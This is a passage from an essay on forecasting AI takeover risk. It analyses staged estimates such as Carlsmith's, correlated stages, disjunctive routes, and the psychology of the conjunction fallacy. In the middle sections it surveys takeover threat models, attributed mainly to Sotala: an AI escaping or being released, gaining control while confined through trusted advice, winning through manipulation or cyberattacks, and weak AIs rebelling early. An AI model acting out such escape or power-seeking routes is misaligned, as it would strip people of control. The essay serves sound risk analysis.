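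For AI takeover, Carlsmith suggests three possible shared causes: a fast or concentrated take-off (AI abilities rising quickly, or in few hands), general incompetence in how civilization responds, and "Eliezer [Yudkowsky] is right about stuff in general". He doubts that the difficulty of making AI safe has much to do with when AI arrives or how well society responds. In his estimates, these are linked mostly because he is unsure whom to believe, like the reader choosing between the pessimist and the optimist. He also sketches an argument with only two premises, that AI arrives by 2070 and that Yudkowsky and his colleagues are right that catastrophe is likely if it does.

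This fixes the arithmetic, but the forecaster now needs a probability for the shared cause. In the two-worlds model, low-risk worlds contribute almost nothing, so the total is about 59% of the probability she gives to high-risk worlds. The total is 29.5% if she gives them 50% and 5.9% if she gives them 10%, so two people who agree about every stage within each kind of world can still differ by a factor of five.

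### When one stage makes another less likely

One stage can also make a later stage less likely. If an early AI system does visible damage, governments may pass new rules and companies may spend more on safety. Suppose there is a 60% chance of such damage, and that people fail to bring later systems under control 30% of the time if it happens and 80% of the time if it doesn't. Overall, they fail 50% of the time. A forecaster who ignores the connection multiplies 60% by 50% and gets 30% for damage followed by failure, which is too high. The correct answer is 60% × 30%, or 18%.

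A disaster can be both a warning and a bad sign about the people in charge. A company that fixes three faults, each only after it has hurt somebody, has shown that it repairs its products but doesn't foresee their problems. That is worrying if nobody will get a chance to repair the fourth. Carlsmith's 40% for premise 5 has to account for both effects. Which is stronger depends on how companies and governments behave after a disaster, which we can't learn from the inequality.

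### Uncertainty about the stage probabilities themselves

*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, a contest essay by a health economist, starts from uncertainty about the stages, as the two-worlds model does, but arrives at a lower figure. The Future Fund, a grantmaker, ran the contest and offered prizes for changing its estimates about AI. Its central estimate was a 15% chance of catastrophe from out-of-control AI if advanced AI is invented. The essay's headline figure is 1.6%.

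The author surveyed 42 people from online communities with an interest in AI risk, using a version of Carlsmith's premises that assumes AI will be invented, has no 2070 deadline, and adds a stage to exclude cases where somebody deliberately gives an AI a catastrophic task. The average answers for the six stages multiply to 18.7%. Respondents also estimated the chance of catastrophe directly, and their average was 23.2%. Among the 14 people who called themselves experts, the staged figure was 29.6% and the direct one 39.1%. The staged figure is lower in both groups, as the critics would predict, but only by about a fifth to a quarter, and some people may have adjusted one answer to match the others.

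The author reached 1.6% with a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used to study why we see no alien civilizations. A computer picked one person's answer at random for each of the six stages, so the answers usually came from several people. It multiplied the six answers and repeated the process 5,000 times. More than half of the results were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or higher.

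Most results are low because one low answer makes the product small, and the other answers, being at most 100%, can't raise it. For example, picking at random between the earlier pessimist's and optimist's answers for each of five stages gives 32 equally likely combinations, and half of them come to less than 0.1%. The one combination that uses the pessimist's 90% at every stage comes to 59% and accounts for more than half of the 3.1% average.

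The essay's 1.6% is a geometric mean of odds, calculated by converting the 5,000 results to odds, multiplying them together, taking the 5,000th root and converting back to a probability. Very low results have a large effect on this kind of average. When the author dropped the highest and lowest tenth of the answers at each stage, the geometric mean rose to about 7%. The ordinary mean of the original 5,000 results was 9.6%, six times the headline figure.

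Critics objected that fair betting odds follow the ordinary mean of the probabilities. Suppose half the houses in a town have a 10% chance of burning down each year and the other half have a 0.1% chance, and nobody knows which are which. An insurer who covers 1,000 of these houses for $100,000 each should expect about 50 fires a year. To break even, she must charge about $5,050 per house, which corresponds to the mean risk of 5.05%. The geometric mean of the odds gives a risk of about 1%, and she would soon go bankrupt if she used it to set a premium of $1,000.

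The author mildly preferred the geometric mean but cared more about the spread of results than about any single figure. If the risk is probably either very low or very high, a funder should try to find out which before deciding how to spend its money. This advice is sensible, and a funder can follow it while still using the ordinary mean for bets.

Uncertainty about the stages does not by itself lower the ordinary mean. If the answers at different stages are independent, the mean of their product equals the product of their means. The two differ only if high answers at one stage tend to go with high answers, or with low ones, at another. The averages behind the 18.7% don't multiply to 9.6% because they are also geometric means of odds.

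In this survey, people who gave a high estimate for one stage tended to give high estimates for the others. When the author kept each person's six answers together instead of mixing answers from different people, the ordinary mean rose from 9.6% to about 17.3%, and the geometric mean rose from 1.6% to about 2.3%. Missing answers may explain part of the change. The author had warned that the method was fragile if the stages were correlated, but thought an error of this size was tolerable when the estimates were uncertain by a factor of ten or more.

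Each person's answers belong together if people disagree because of one underlying question, such as how well institutions cope with new dangers. The survey then implies a mean of about 17%, slightly above the 15% that the essay was meant to lower. Mixing different people's answers makes sense if each person is right about some stages and wrong about others for unrelated reasons.

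## Routes left off the list, and which side has to get everything right

Even a forecaster who allows perfectly for shared causes has only worked out how likely takeover is by the route she listed. Like the commuter who forgets that a colleague might drive her to work, she has left out the other ways to reach the same result:

P(takeover) = P(takeover by the listed route) + P(takeover some other way)

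"Some other way" means that takeover happens even though at least one listed stage doesn't. This can't overlap with takeover through all the listed stages, and its probability can't be negative, so the product of the stage probabilities is a lower bound on the probability of takeover if those stage probabilities are right. A forecaster who overestimates them can still end up above the true total.

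### What Carlsmith's premises leave out

Carlsmith treats his estimate as a lower bound for this reason. Besides systems that people build out of curiosity, he gives these examples of how power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe while one of his premises is false:

- Somebody deploys a dangerous system unintentionally, though it never looked attractive to deploy.
- Making AI safe turns out to be easy, and people bungle it anyway.
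- A system seeks power although it doesn't meet Carlsmith's definition, perhaps because it is a poor planner.

Soares mostly had unintended deployment in mind, along with a general category of odd violations of Carlsmith's conditions. Max Harms later made a list of omitted routes for a different staged estimate. Carlsmith also leaves out some AI disasters on purpose, such as AI giving too much power to the wrong people. These aren't takeovers, so leaving them out doesn't make his takeover estimate too low, but his 5% doesn't cover all the risk from AI.

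Carlsmith doubts that the missing routes add much. In his replies to *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he says that nearly all the main stories of catastrophe involve strong incentives and a hard safety problem. He doesn't think the exceptions account for anything close to half of the risk. If he is right, the true total is less than twice the product of his stage probabilities.

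His own numbers show how common the exceptions would have to be. They imply a 13.5% chance that his first four premises are all true, and a 51.5% chance that people can build these systems by 2070 but premise 2, 3 or 4 is false. In the remaining 35%, nobody can build them by then, and the table counts those worlds as safe.

| Chance of takeover if premise 2, 3 or 4 is false | Total chance of takeover by 2070 | Share of the total from omitted routes |
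|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.4% | 0% |
| 2% | 6.4% | 16% |
| 10% | 10.6% | 49% |
| 25% | 18.3% | 70% |
| 100% | 56.9% | 90% |

The percentage point or two that Carlsmith would add for omitted routes corresponds to 2 to 4% in the first column. To double his total, takeover would have to happen in about one in ten of these worlds. That is a high rate, because in each of them people had little reason to build the systems, or could make safe ones without much extra difficulty, or never suffered a trillion dollars of damage. Even the last row is below Soares's 77%, so omitted routes can't explain the gap between the two estimates unless Carlsmith's 65% for premise 1 is also too low.

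Eli Lifland, a forecaster who reviewed the report, gave its six premises probabilities that multiply to 30%. He guessed 35 to 40% for existential catastrophe from AI by any route, so between a seventh and a quarter of his total comes from outside the premises. Some of that may come from disasters that Carlsmith deliberately excludes.

A forecaster can also reduce the omissions by making the stages broader. Carlsmith's three-premise version drops the requirement of strong incentives, so it covers systems that people build out of curiosity. Every world that satisfies the six premises also satisfies the three, so the shorter list should give a total at least as high. But his numbers multiply to 4.6% for the shorter list and 5.1% for the longer one. The difference is small enough to be rounding, but the totals still include no added probability for the extra routes.

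### Lists that only look complete

The second term of the formula is hard to estimate, and counting the omissions that come to mind isn't a reliable way to do it. *The Most Common Bad Argument In These Parts*, a forum post, uses the term "exhaustive free association" for the mistake of ruling out A, B, C and D, failing to think of anything else, and concluding that nothing is left. Listing whatever comes to mind usually works for planning a party, because most people have been to enough parties to know what one needs, but nobody has that kind of experience with AI takeover.

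The post's AI example is superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests, who estimated the chance that AI kills everyone. According to the post, they considered pandemics, nuclear war and chemical weapons, decided that none would reach everyone, and gave a very low probability. They missed possibilities such as an AI that controls all industry and overheats the atmosphere as a by-product.

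A commenter who took part in the tournament remembers it differently, saying that most superforecasters didn't list those methods. Instead, they tried to imagine how AI could differ enough from normal technology to attempt something like starting a nuclear war, and mostly couldn't. If so, they rejected an early stage, and a longer list of ways to kill people wouldn't have changed their answer.

Another commenter suggests listing what people need to stay alive, such as farmland, clean water and breathable air, and asking whether AI could take each one away. That list is easier to complete than a list of weapons. It also led to a route missing from the disaster list, in which AI systems earn enough money to outbid humanity for land.

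### The case for many routes

Kaj Sotala has done the most to set out the alternatives. In *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, Sotala (2018) objects that most discussion of AI risk follows a single story, in which a research group builds an AI that becomes superintelligent, escapes, and takes over the world. Concentrating on this story can lead people to miss other dangers, and critics can fairly complain that it depends on many specific details.

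He therefore lists alternatives for each part of the story. The AI might not have to escape, because its owners might release it to make money or keep up with competitors. They might also release it because they trust it, think it deserves freedom, are criminals, or are desperate. It could even be in control while confined. Sotala imagines an AI that officially only advises a company, but whose advice has always been right, so no employee will risk their job by going against it.

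An AI might also be able to take over without being superintelligent, if it were excellent at cyberattacks, biological weapons or manipulating people but mediocre at everything else. In *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, the book chapter that the post summarises, Sotala says that such abilities could appear anywhere between today's narrow systems and full superintelligence. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) similarly argues that an AI able to do science and engineering could quickly outperform humans through any one of several advantages, such as speed or mathematical ability, even if it had none of the others at first.

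These are good reasons to raise the probability of particular stages, but they don't remove the need for several stages. Suppose takeover requires an AI that is capable enough, wants power and can act freely. For the last stage, a forecaster gives a 20% chance that the AI escapes, 50% that its owners release it and 20% that it gains control while confined. If these are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 68%. If she had considered only escape, she would have used 20%, and her estimate of takeover would have been less than a third as high. She still has to multiply the 68% by the probabilities of the other two stages.

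*Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a post on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, describes Carlsmith's model as conjunctive and Soares's as disjunctive, and calls both simplifications. A real disaster might happen if conditions 1 and 2 are both true, or if condition 3 is true. Its probability would then be at least that of condition 3, however unlikely the other two are.

Some of Sotala's scenarios also stop short of takeover. In one, many weak AI systems rebel early because each fears that a rival will act first, and they do catastrophic damage before people contain them. Sotala includes this scenario because he is also interested in disasters that kill ten million people or more. He thinks such a disaster could make a later takeover more likely by disrupting governments and long-term planning, but it shouldn't get full weight in a takeover estimate.

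### How adding routes goes wrong

A long list of routes can push an estimate up as easily as a long list of stages can push it down. Suppose there are ten mutually exclusive routes to takeover, each with a true probability of 1%. The total is 10%. A forecaster who is reluctant to go as low as 1% might give each route 5%, which makes the total 50%. With 25 routes she would reach 125%, which is impossible.

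A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum has proposed calling this a reverse multiple-stage fallacy. The writer says that people rarely write the sum down and are more likely to say that the case for something is disjunctive, leaving the reader to imagine a large total. The writer adds that a disjunctive argument is not a mistake in itself, because the total is too high only if someone overestimates the probability of the parts. Listing the parts may encourage such overestimates, since people tend to think an event more likely when it is broken into particular cases.

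Adding also goes wrong when routes can happen together. Sotala (2016), in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, describes four ways for AI to gain a decisive advantage over humans and points out that they aren't mutually exclusive. An AI that had slowly gathered a lot of power might then find a way to make itself far more capable. A forecaster who adds the probabilities of the slow route and the sudden one counts that world twice. For two routes, the correct formula subtracts the overlap:

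P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

For longer lists it is easier to calculate the chance that none of the routes happens and subtract it from one:

P(A or B or C) = 1 − P(not A) × P(not B given not A) × P(not C given neither A nor B)

Conditional probabilities matter here as much as in a staged estimate. Suppose each of ten routes has a 5% chance. Adding them gives 50%, and the formula gives 40% if they are independent. Now suppose they all depend on whether AI is very hard to control. There is a 10% chance that it is, and each route then has a 41% chance. Otherwise, each has a 1% chance. Every route still has a 5% chance overall, but the chance of at least one is only 19%, because when one route happens, others usually do too. A forecaster who ignores shared causes therefore underestimates a conjunction (all of the events happen) and overestimates a disjunction (at least one happens).

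Avoiding one route sometimes makes another more likely. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) points out that restricting access to powerful AI may help against some dangers but add to the risk that a few people hold too much power. Wide access has the opposite problem. Routes that trade off like this seldom happen together, so their total probability is closer to the simple sum, though it can't exceed it.

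### Writing survival as a conjunction

The longer formula treats survival as a conjunction, because humanity has to avoid A, B and C. Soares thinks this is the natural way to describe the problem, and that Carlsmith got a low risk partly by choosing the other one. He offers an example in which humanity survives to 2070 only if three things are true:

1. People have at least 20 years to prepare.
2. The technical problem of making AI safe is fairly easy.
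3. AI researchers take that problem seriously and handle it competently.

Somebody who wanted to seem uncertain might give these three premises probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%. Multiplying these numbers, which Soares says aren't his own, gives a 22.5% chance of survival, and so a 77.5% chance of catastrophe. But the same person would give 50% to each of three premises for catastrophe and conclude that its probability was only 12.5%.

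Soares wants forecasters to write one conjunction for catastrophe and another for survival, then reconcile them. The survival version in Carlsmith's appendix can't serve as the second one, because it only restates his original argument. Its 95% and the original 5% have to add up to 100% if he fills them in consistently, so forecasters can't use either number to find a mistake in the other. Soares's three conditions come from a separate account of how things could go well, so the probabilities a forecaster gives them can conflict with that forecaster's numbers for catastrophe.

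The 12.5% and 77.5% estimates of catastrophe no longer conflict if neither outcome requires every condition on its list. The forecaster then has a 12.5% chance of catastrophe by the listed route and, if the three good conditions guarantee survival, a 22.5% chance of survival by the other. These add up to 35%. To get an overall estimate, she still has to decide how much of the remaining 65% ends in catastrophe.

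Carlsmith essentially replies that the example leaves out routes to survival. He thinks we might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, and that a not very competent field might solve an easy version of the problem. He adds that it isn't clear what "the probability that we need all three" would mean, since he already gives survival a substantial chance when one of them is missing.

One can avoid that puzzle by asking how often humanity survives when at least one condition fails. If the three conditions hold 22.5% of the time and guarantee survival, Carlsmith's 95% overall chance of survival requires a survival rate of about 94% in the remaining cases. Soares's 23% requires a rate below 1%. Both rates are hard to defend without a detailed argument, and 94% looks less cautious than a list of six middling probabilities. Carlsmith called the framing helpful.

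Pessimists can also misuse conjunctions, by listing many things that must all go right. In July 2022 Soares published a much longer list of this kind, covering governments, companies and technical research, and he anticipated the objection that he was committing the fallacy in reverse. He agreed that the items are correlated, since a civilization competent enough to solve one is more likely to solve the others, and that some can substitute for others. For example, a very good technical solution might make up for a badly run company.

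For this reason, Soares said, adding items can't push the chance of survival below the chance that he is wrong about how competent humanity will be. Suppose there is a 10% chance that humanity is competent, in which case it passes each of ten tests 95% of the time, and that otherwise it passes each 30% of the time. The chance of passing all ten is 6%, but multiplying together the average chances of passing each test gives 0.004%. Soares still put the risk above 90% because he sees little sign of competence, and the length of his list adds very little to that estimate.

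### Reaching a lasting safe state

Lifland has a related complaint about Carlsmith's framing. Players of a strategy board game look for positions from which they are likely to win, and he thinks forecasters should likewise ask how humanity could reach a state in which nobody will deploy AI that disempowers it. For example, the major developers might agree to slow down, while safer AI systems watch for dangerous ones and help with safety research.

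Lifland thinks that Carlsmith's premises lead readers to picture a particular AI system, or set of systems, and ask whether it would take over, which makes it easy to forget how many developers there may be and how long the danger may last. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that somebody deploys an AI that takes over. A forecaster who pictures one deployment may think the risk is small, but the total risk over 40 years is 55%. If the world reached a lasting safe state after ten years, the total would be 18%. Lifland suspects that this accumulation of risk justifies very high probabilities for some premises, and that people avoid giving them because they would feel overconfident.

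Carlsmith agreed that it matters whether the world reaches a state where no one will deploy such systems. But he thought asking about a good final outcome in general was too broad, because it would bring in people misusing safe AI, disasters unrelated to AI, and mediocre futures. Lifland replied that forecasters could still study which states are stable enough to avoid catastrophe without asking which are best.

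That narrower question is useful, but it doesn't replace an estimate of the risk by a given date. Humanity could reach 2070 without a takeover and still have no lasting protection against one. A forecaster who assumes that surviving until 2070 requires lasting safety will therefore overstate the risk by that date, although her figure might be right for the longer run.

### Two dozen things on the first try

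Zack M. Davis accuses pessimists of the fallacy in *Generalization and the Multiple Stage Fallacy*, a dialogue between a pessimist called Doomimir and a doubter called Simplicia. Doomimir worries about the first critical try, the first time an AI is too powerful for people to correct if its goals are wrong. Tests on weaker systems may be misleading, because many things will have changed by then. If two dozen things change and engineers prepare for three-quarters of them, he says, some of their solutions will still fail, and every change they didn't anticipate will cause a failure too.

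Simplicia asks whether this is the multiple-stage fallacy. Suppose the true chance that everything goes right is 90%, and somebody splits that outcome into 24 requirements. Even if they give each requirement 95%, the product is only 0.95²⁴, or about 29%. To reach 90%, each requirement needs about 99.6%, which few people would dare to give. She takes this as a clue that the requirements aren't independent and that the split was a bad one.

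Her other argument draws on AI image generators, which used one general method of learning from examples to learn, among other things, what hands look like, what birds look like and which colours go together. A sceptic could once have listed everything such a system had to learn and concluded that it would never get it all right. If good behaviour in AI carries over to new situations in a similar way, the two dozen requirements might mostly be met or missed together. Doomimir calls this a stupid question, and Davis ends the dialogue without an answer.

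The need for 99.6% doesn't by itself show that the split is bad. A passenger jet has thousands of parts that must work, and most flights are safe because engineers have made each part extremely reliable or given it a backup. But they learned to do this from many failures, and a commenter on the dialogue makes the same point about image generators. The early ones produced bizarre pictures, and developers could keep improving them because a bad picture does little harm. Doomimir worries about a case where nobody gets to try again after the first serious failure. The comparison with image generators therefore supports Simplicia on whether the requirements are connected, but not on whether people can meet them on the first attempt.

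Other commenters discuss what the fallacy is. One jokes about a "multiple stage fallacy fallacy", the belief that the chain rule is false. Another blames the error more on treating dependent stages as independent than on reluctance to give extreme probabilities. For example, if a jar's jelly beans are all red, all green or all blue, with equal probability, the chance of drawing 100 blue ones is 1/3. Treating the draws as independent would give (1/3)^100, which is almost zero.

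Another commenter questions whether the first critical try has to come. As people get better at containing AI, a system that would be unstoppable today might become manageable. If containment always stayed ahead of AI capabilities, humanity could survive without getting Doomimir's two dozen things right. But the commenter thinks containing a superintelligence on the current schedule is as doubtful as making one safe.

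## The conjunction fallacy in the laboratory

A forecaster who gives up multiplying stages has to judge the whole outcome at once, and people tend to overrate an outcome that makes a good story. The best-known evidence comes from *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), in which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman describe dozens of problems that they put to more than 3,000 people. They designed the problems to produce errors, so the percentages below don't measure how often people make such errors in daily life.

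### The Linda problem

Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared a good deal about discrimination and social justice as a student, and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. This description makes her sound like a feminist and not much like a bank teller. People ranked eight statements about her from most to least probable. One was that she is a bank teller, and another was that she is both a bank teller and an active feminist. Anyone who ranks the second of these above the first commits the conjunction fallacy.

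In the indirect version, one group's list had the conjunction, and another group's list had its two parts separately. Among 86 students with no training in statistics, the feminist bank teller had an average rank of 3.3 and the bank teller 4.3, where 1 is the most probable. In the direct version, 88 students saw both statements in the same list, and 89% of them ranked the conjunction as more probable. So did 85% of 32 doctoral students in decision science, who had taken advanced courses in probability.

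Tversky and Kahneman had expected people to notice the problem once they saw both statements. They then tried what they call "increasingly desperate manipulations" to make the relation between the two obvious.

| Task | People | Share who favoured the conjunction |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the more probable of the two statements | 142 | 85% |
| Rate each statement on a nine-point scale | 119 | 82% |
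| The same, with "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" added to the bank teller statement | 75 | 57% |
| Choose which statement to bet on for an imaginary $10 | 60 | 56% |
| Rate each statement (graduate students who had taken several statistics courses) | 64 | 36% |

Another 58 students read two arguments and picked the more convincing one. The first was that all feminist bank tellers are bank tellers, and the second was that Linda resembles a feminist more than she resembles a bank teller. Most of the students (65%) chose the second argument.

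Statistical training helped only in the most transparent version, where people could see that they were comparing a class with part of itself. In the indirect version, the trained students made the same error as everyone else. Someone who gives a direct estimate of AI takeover is usually in the same position as the students in the indirect version, since no one gives her a simpler claim to compare it with.

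### Forecasts of a diplomatic break and a flood

In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman tested 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations that year. Everyone answered on a nine-value scale from "less than .01%" to "50% or more". The geometric mean was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. In another pair, the forecasters put the probability of a 30% drop in American oil consumption at 0.22%, and the probability of the same drop together with a dramatic rise in oil prices at 0.36%.

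Three months earlier, 245 students had judged several events of this kind, again each seeing only one version. One group put the probability of a flood somewhere in North America that drowned more than 1,000 people at 2.2%, while another put the probability of an earthquake in California causing such a flood at 3.1%.

The estimates for the longer versions were higher by factors of about 3.4, 1.6 and 1.4, and the true inconsistencies are probably larger. Dividing the forecasters' 0.47% by 3.4 only reduces it to the 0.14% estimated for a break in relations alone, and the two probabilities should be equal only if relations could never break down without an invasion of Poland. If the forecasters thought that half of the possible breaks would involve an invasion, the estimate for the conjunction should have been 0.07%, and theirs was too high by a factor of nearly seven.

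These results don't show which of the two numbers was wrong. The forecasters who read only about a suspension may have failed to think of anything that could cause one, and their estimate of 0.14% may have been too low. The others were given a plausible cause, so a higher estimate from them would have been reasonable. Relations were not suspended in 1983, but one would expect that on either estimate.

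In *Conjunction Fallacy*, Yudkowsky concludes that added details can make an event seem more plausible while making it less probable, and he asks readers how many details their favourite futurist adds. This is a fair warning about detailed predictions of takeover, but the same experiment is also consistent with people underestimating the probability of takeover when nobody has told them how it might happen.

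### Why the longer story seems likelier

Tversky and Kahneman explain the Linda result by representativeness, meaning that people judge how well she fits a type and use that judgment as a probability. To test this, they had 88 other students rank the eight statements by how closely Linda resembled the typical member of each group. The average ranks correlated 0.98 with the average ranks for probability. When the researchers removed the sketch and described Linda only as a 31-year-old woman, nearly everyone judged the conjunction less probable than its parts.

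Experts also committed the fallacy in their own subject. The researchers gave 103 hospital doctors short case descriptions, such as a woman with a blood clot in her lungs, and asked them to rank possible symptoms. Partial paralysis is very unusual in such a patient, while shortness of breath is typical. When the list included both the unusual symptom alone and a pair like "shortness of breath and partial paralysis", an average of 91% of the doctors ranked the pair higher.

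Takeover stories depend more on causes than on resemblance, and a causal link can produce the same error. In another problem, students read about a businessman under police investigation and ranked possible findings by probability. Of 86 students, 23% thought it more likely that he had killed an employee than that he was a drug addict. Another 85 students saw a version that added a motive, that he had killed the employee to stop him from talking to the police, and 50% ranked this above drug addiction. He could have had other motives, so the longer claim is less probable. Tversky and Kahneman found that adding a motive raises the judged probability when the motive explains the act, seems fairly likely by itself, and isn't the first one people would think of.

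They also tested the link directly. They asked 115 students to consider a Mr. F., picked at random in a survey of men in British Columbia, and to choose the more probable of two statements: that he has had a heart attack, or that he has had a heart attack and is over 55. Of these students, 58% chose the second. In another version, the longer statement was that Mr. F. has had a heart attack and an unrelated Mr. G. is over 55. Only 29% of 90 students chose it, although the chance of a heart attack and the chance of being over 55 were the same as before.

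Their explanation is that people find it easier to judge an effect given its cause than to judge the two together, and that the first judgment raises the second. When asked what share of men over 55 had had a heart attack, students gave 59% on average. In a version of the survey problem that asked for percentages, those who committed the fallacy gave 45% for men who were both over 55 and had had a heart attack. Since 45% is lower than 59%, they hadn't simply answered the first question, but their answers may have shifted towards the higher figure. Someone imagining how AI might take over could make the same mistake. They might picture a system that has already escaped and wants power, judge that it would probably succeed, and so overestimate the probability of the escape, the motive and the success together.

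People might also average the probabilities of the parts instead of multiplying them. If Linda has a 10% chance of being a bank teller and an 80% chance of being a feminist, the average is 45%, which is above 10%. But averaging can't explain why fewer people made the error with Mr. G., because the probabilities to average were the same. It also can't explain why people sometimes rate a conjunction as more probable than both of its parts, since an average is never higher than both numbers. In a problem about a student runner, 48% of 96people thought he was more likely to run a fast second half and finish the mile in under four minutes than to do either one alone. Some people may still average, especially when they have the numbers in front of them, and this could account for part of the 29% who still chose the longer statement about Mr. F. and Mr. G.

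Vincenzo Crupi, Branden Fitelson and Katya Tentori later proposed that people confuse how probable a claim is with how strongly the evidence supports it. Suppose 2% of women of Linda's age are bank tellers and a quarter of those are active feminists, so that 0.5% are both. The sketch might lower the chance that Linda is a bank teller to 1%, and raise the chance that she is a feminist, if she is a bank teller, to 80%. The chance that she is both then rises from 0.5% to 0.8%, so the sketch supports the conjunction and counts against "bank teller", even though the conjunction is still less probable.

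In 2013, Tentori and two colleagues tested whether people commit the fallacy more when the added statement is more probable or when the evidence supports it better. One case described a person with a degree in violin performance. Such a person is more likely to own an umbrella than to give music lessons, but the degree supports only the music lessons. People were more inclined to overrate "is an expert mountaineer and gives music lessons" than "is an expert mountaineer and owns an umbrella". If they were averaging the probabilities of the two parts, they would have overrated the umbrella version more, because owning an umbrella is more probable. Tversky and Kahneman's own explanation, that people judge by resemblance to a type, would also favour the music lessons, so this result is better evidence against averaging than against their explanation.

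The random error that Costello and Watts describe would also sometimes lead people to rate a conjunction as more probable than one of its parts. But if the error is the same for both statements, no more than about half of people should do this, and 85% did in the Linda problem.

### Did people misunderstand the question?

Some critics think that most of these people made no error. One suggestion is that they took "Linda is a bank teller" to mean that she is a bank teller and not a feminist, because the next statement mentioned feminism. That would explain some of the answers in the direct versions. It can't explain the forecasts about Poland, as Yudkowsky points out, because nobody who judged the suspension alone had read about an invasion. The doctors were also told that a patient could have several of the listed symptoms, and 60 of the 62 who answered a question about this said they had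 read the list that way.

The psychologists Ralph Hertwig and Gerd Gigerenzer objected to the words "probable" and "and" in the Linda problem. In everyday speech, "probable" can mean something like "believable", and a feminist bank teller may well be a more believable description of Linda. Tversky and Kahneman had tried to rule this out with a bet that used neither word. They told students that a die with four green faces and two red ones would be rolled 20 times. Players chose a sequence of colours and won $25 if it came up on successive rolls. One option was red, green, red, red, red. Another was the same sequence with an extra green at the start, so it could never win unless the shorter one had also come up. Of the 125 students who played for real money, 65% chose the longer sequence, apparently because its mix of colours looked more like the die.

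Later experiments found the fallacy as often with bets as with questions about probability, even when the wording made clear that both parts had to be true. This suggests that people interpreting "probable" differently explains at most part of the effect.

The critics had a stronger case that asking for frequencies reduces the fallacy. In the heart attack survey, 65% of 147 students gave a higher percentage for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for men who had had a heart attack. When asked instead how many of 100 men fitted each description, 25% of 117 students made the same mistake. The figure fell to 11% among 360 students who first estimated how many of the 100 were over 55. Hertwig and Gigerenzer later asked how many of 200 women like Linda were bank tellers and how many were feminist bank tellers, and the effect disappeared.

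In those studies each person judged both groups, and picturing 100 men makes it easy to see that one group is inside the other. Kahneman and Tversky replied in 1996 with a test in which different people judged each group, and the effect returned. Hertwig then pointed out that "bank tellers and active feminists" could mean everyone who is one or the other, just as "we invited friends and colleagues" doesn't mean only the colleagues who are also friends. He tested this in Munich with groups of 30 students. One group estimated, on average, that 132 out of 1,000 women like Linda were bank tellers. The average was 337 in the group asked about "bank tellers and active feminists", but 125 in the group asked about bank tellers "who are active in the feminist movement".

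### A joint experiment and its replication

Kahneman and Hertwig agreed to settle the matter together, with Barbara Mellers as referee. *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) compared "bank tellers and feminists" with "bank tellers and are feminists", which can only mean people who are both. Hertwig predicted that the clearer wording would remove the effect, and Kahneman predicted that it wouldn't. Each participant judged only one of the descriptions, and the table gives the average estimate of how many out of 100 women like Linda fit it. The last row comes from a replication twenty years later.

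| Experiment | Other groups to judge | Bank tellers | "and" | "and are" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | One | 24.6 | 39.9 | 40.2 |
| Second, proposed by Hertwig | None | 21.4 | 30.4 | 21.8 |
| Third, proposed by Kahneman | Five, ranked before estimating | 14.3 | 26.4 | 22.8 |
| 2021 replication | None | 9.9 | 18.8 | 19.6 |

Kahneman was right in the first and third experiments and Hertwig in the second, but neither had expected the other groups on the list to matter so much. Kahneman argued that people think in types when they compare several groups, but read the words carefully when they answer a single question. Hertwig noted that the extra groups in the third experiment had lowered the estimate for bank tellers and barely changed the estimate for the "and are" wording, so an experimenter could create or remove the effect by choosing which other groups to ask about. Part of that change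 may have come from differences between the participants, since the first two experiments used students in Ohio and the third used students at Berkeley.

In a much larger replication, *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021) recruited 1,032 people online and preregistered their predictions. They left out the other groups, as in the experiment that had favoured Hertwig. People still estimated about twice as many feminist bank tellers as bank tellers, and the clearer wording made no difference. This is good evidence that confusion over "and" does not cause the Linda effect.

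The same people showed no conjunction effect when they judged a character called James, a rebellious dropout from a family of artists. They estimated that 18 of 100 men like him were Republicans and that 15 or 16 were both Republicans and artists. The replication database at FORRT, an organisation that promotes open research, lists the overall result as mixed in its entry for *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects*.

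The two characters differ in how strongly the description favours the added detail. For Linda, people estimated that 58 in 100 were feminists and 10 in 100 were bank tellers. For James, they estimated that 36 in 100 were artists and 18 in 100 were Republicans, so the likely detail could do less to raise the estimate for the combination. Mellers and colleagues had suggested the same reason for finding no effect with James in their first experiment. If this explanation is correct, a takeover story should be more likely to mislead when it combines an improbable event with details that seem almost certain than when every step sounds doubtful.

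### Bets on several draws

Ten years before the Linda paper, Maya Bar-Hillel's *On the subjective probability of compound events* (1973) reported a related error in a task without characters or stories. People chose between bets on drawing marbles from a bag. In one comparison, they could bet on drawing a red marble from a bag that was half red, or on drawing red seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, putting the marble back each time. The first bet has a 50% chance of winning and the second has a chance of 0.9⁷, or about 48%. Most people preferred the second.

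Participants also preferred the single 50% draw to a bet on getting red at least once in seven tries from a bag that was 10% red. That bet wins unless all seven marbles are white, so its chance of winning is 1 − 0.9⁷, or 52%. People had overestimated the probability of the conjunction and underestimated that of the disjunction. The usual explanation is that they start from the probability of a single draw, 90% for the conjunction and 10% for the disjunction, and don't adjust far enough.

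We can't tell from these choices how large the error was, because a person would have preferred the seven draws to the even bet whether they put the chance of winning at 51% or 80%. People can also overestimate a conjunction without ranking "A and B" above B. Someone who gives the seven draws a 70% chance has kept the conjunction below the 90% chance of each draw, but the correct figure is about 48%, so the estimate is still 22 points too high.

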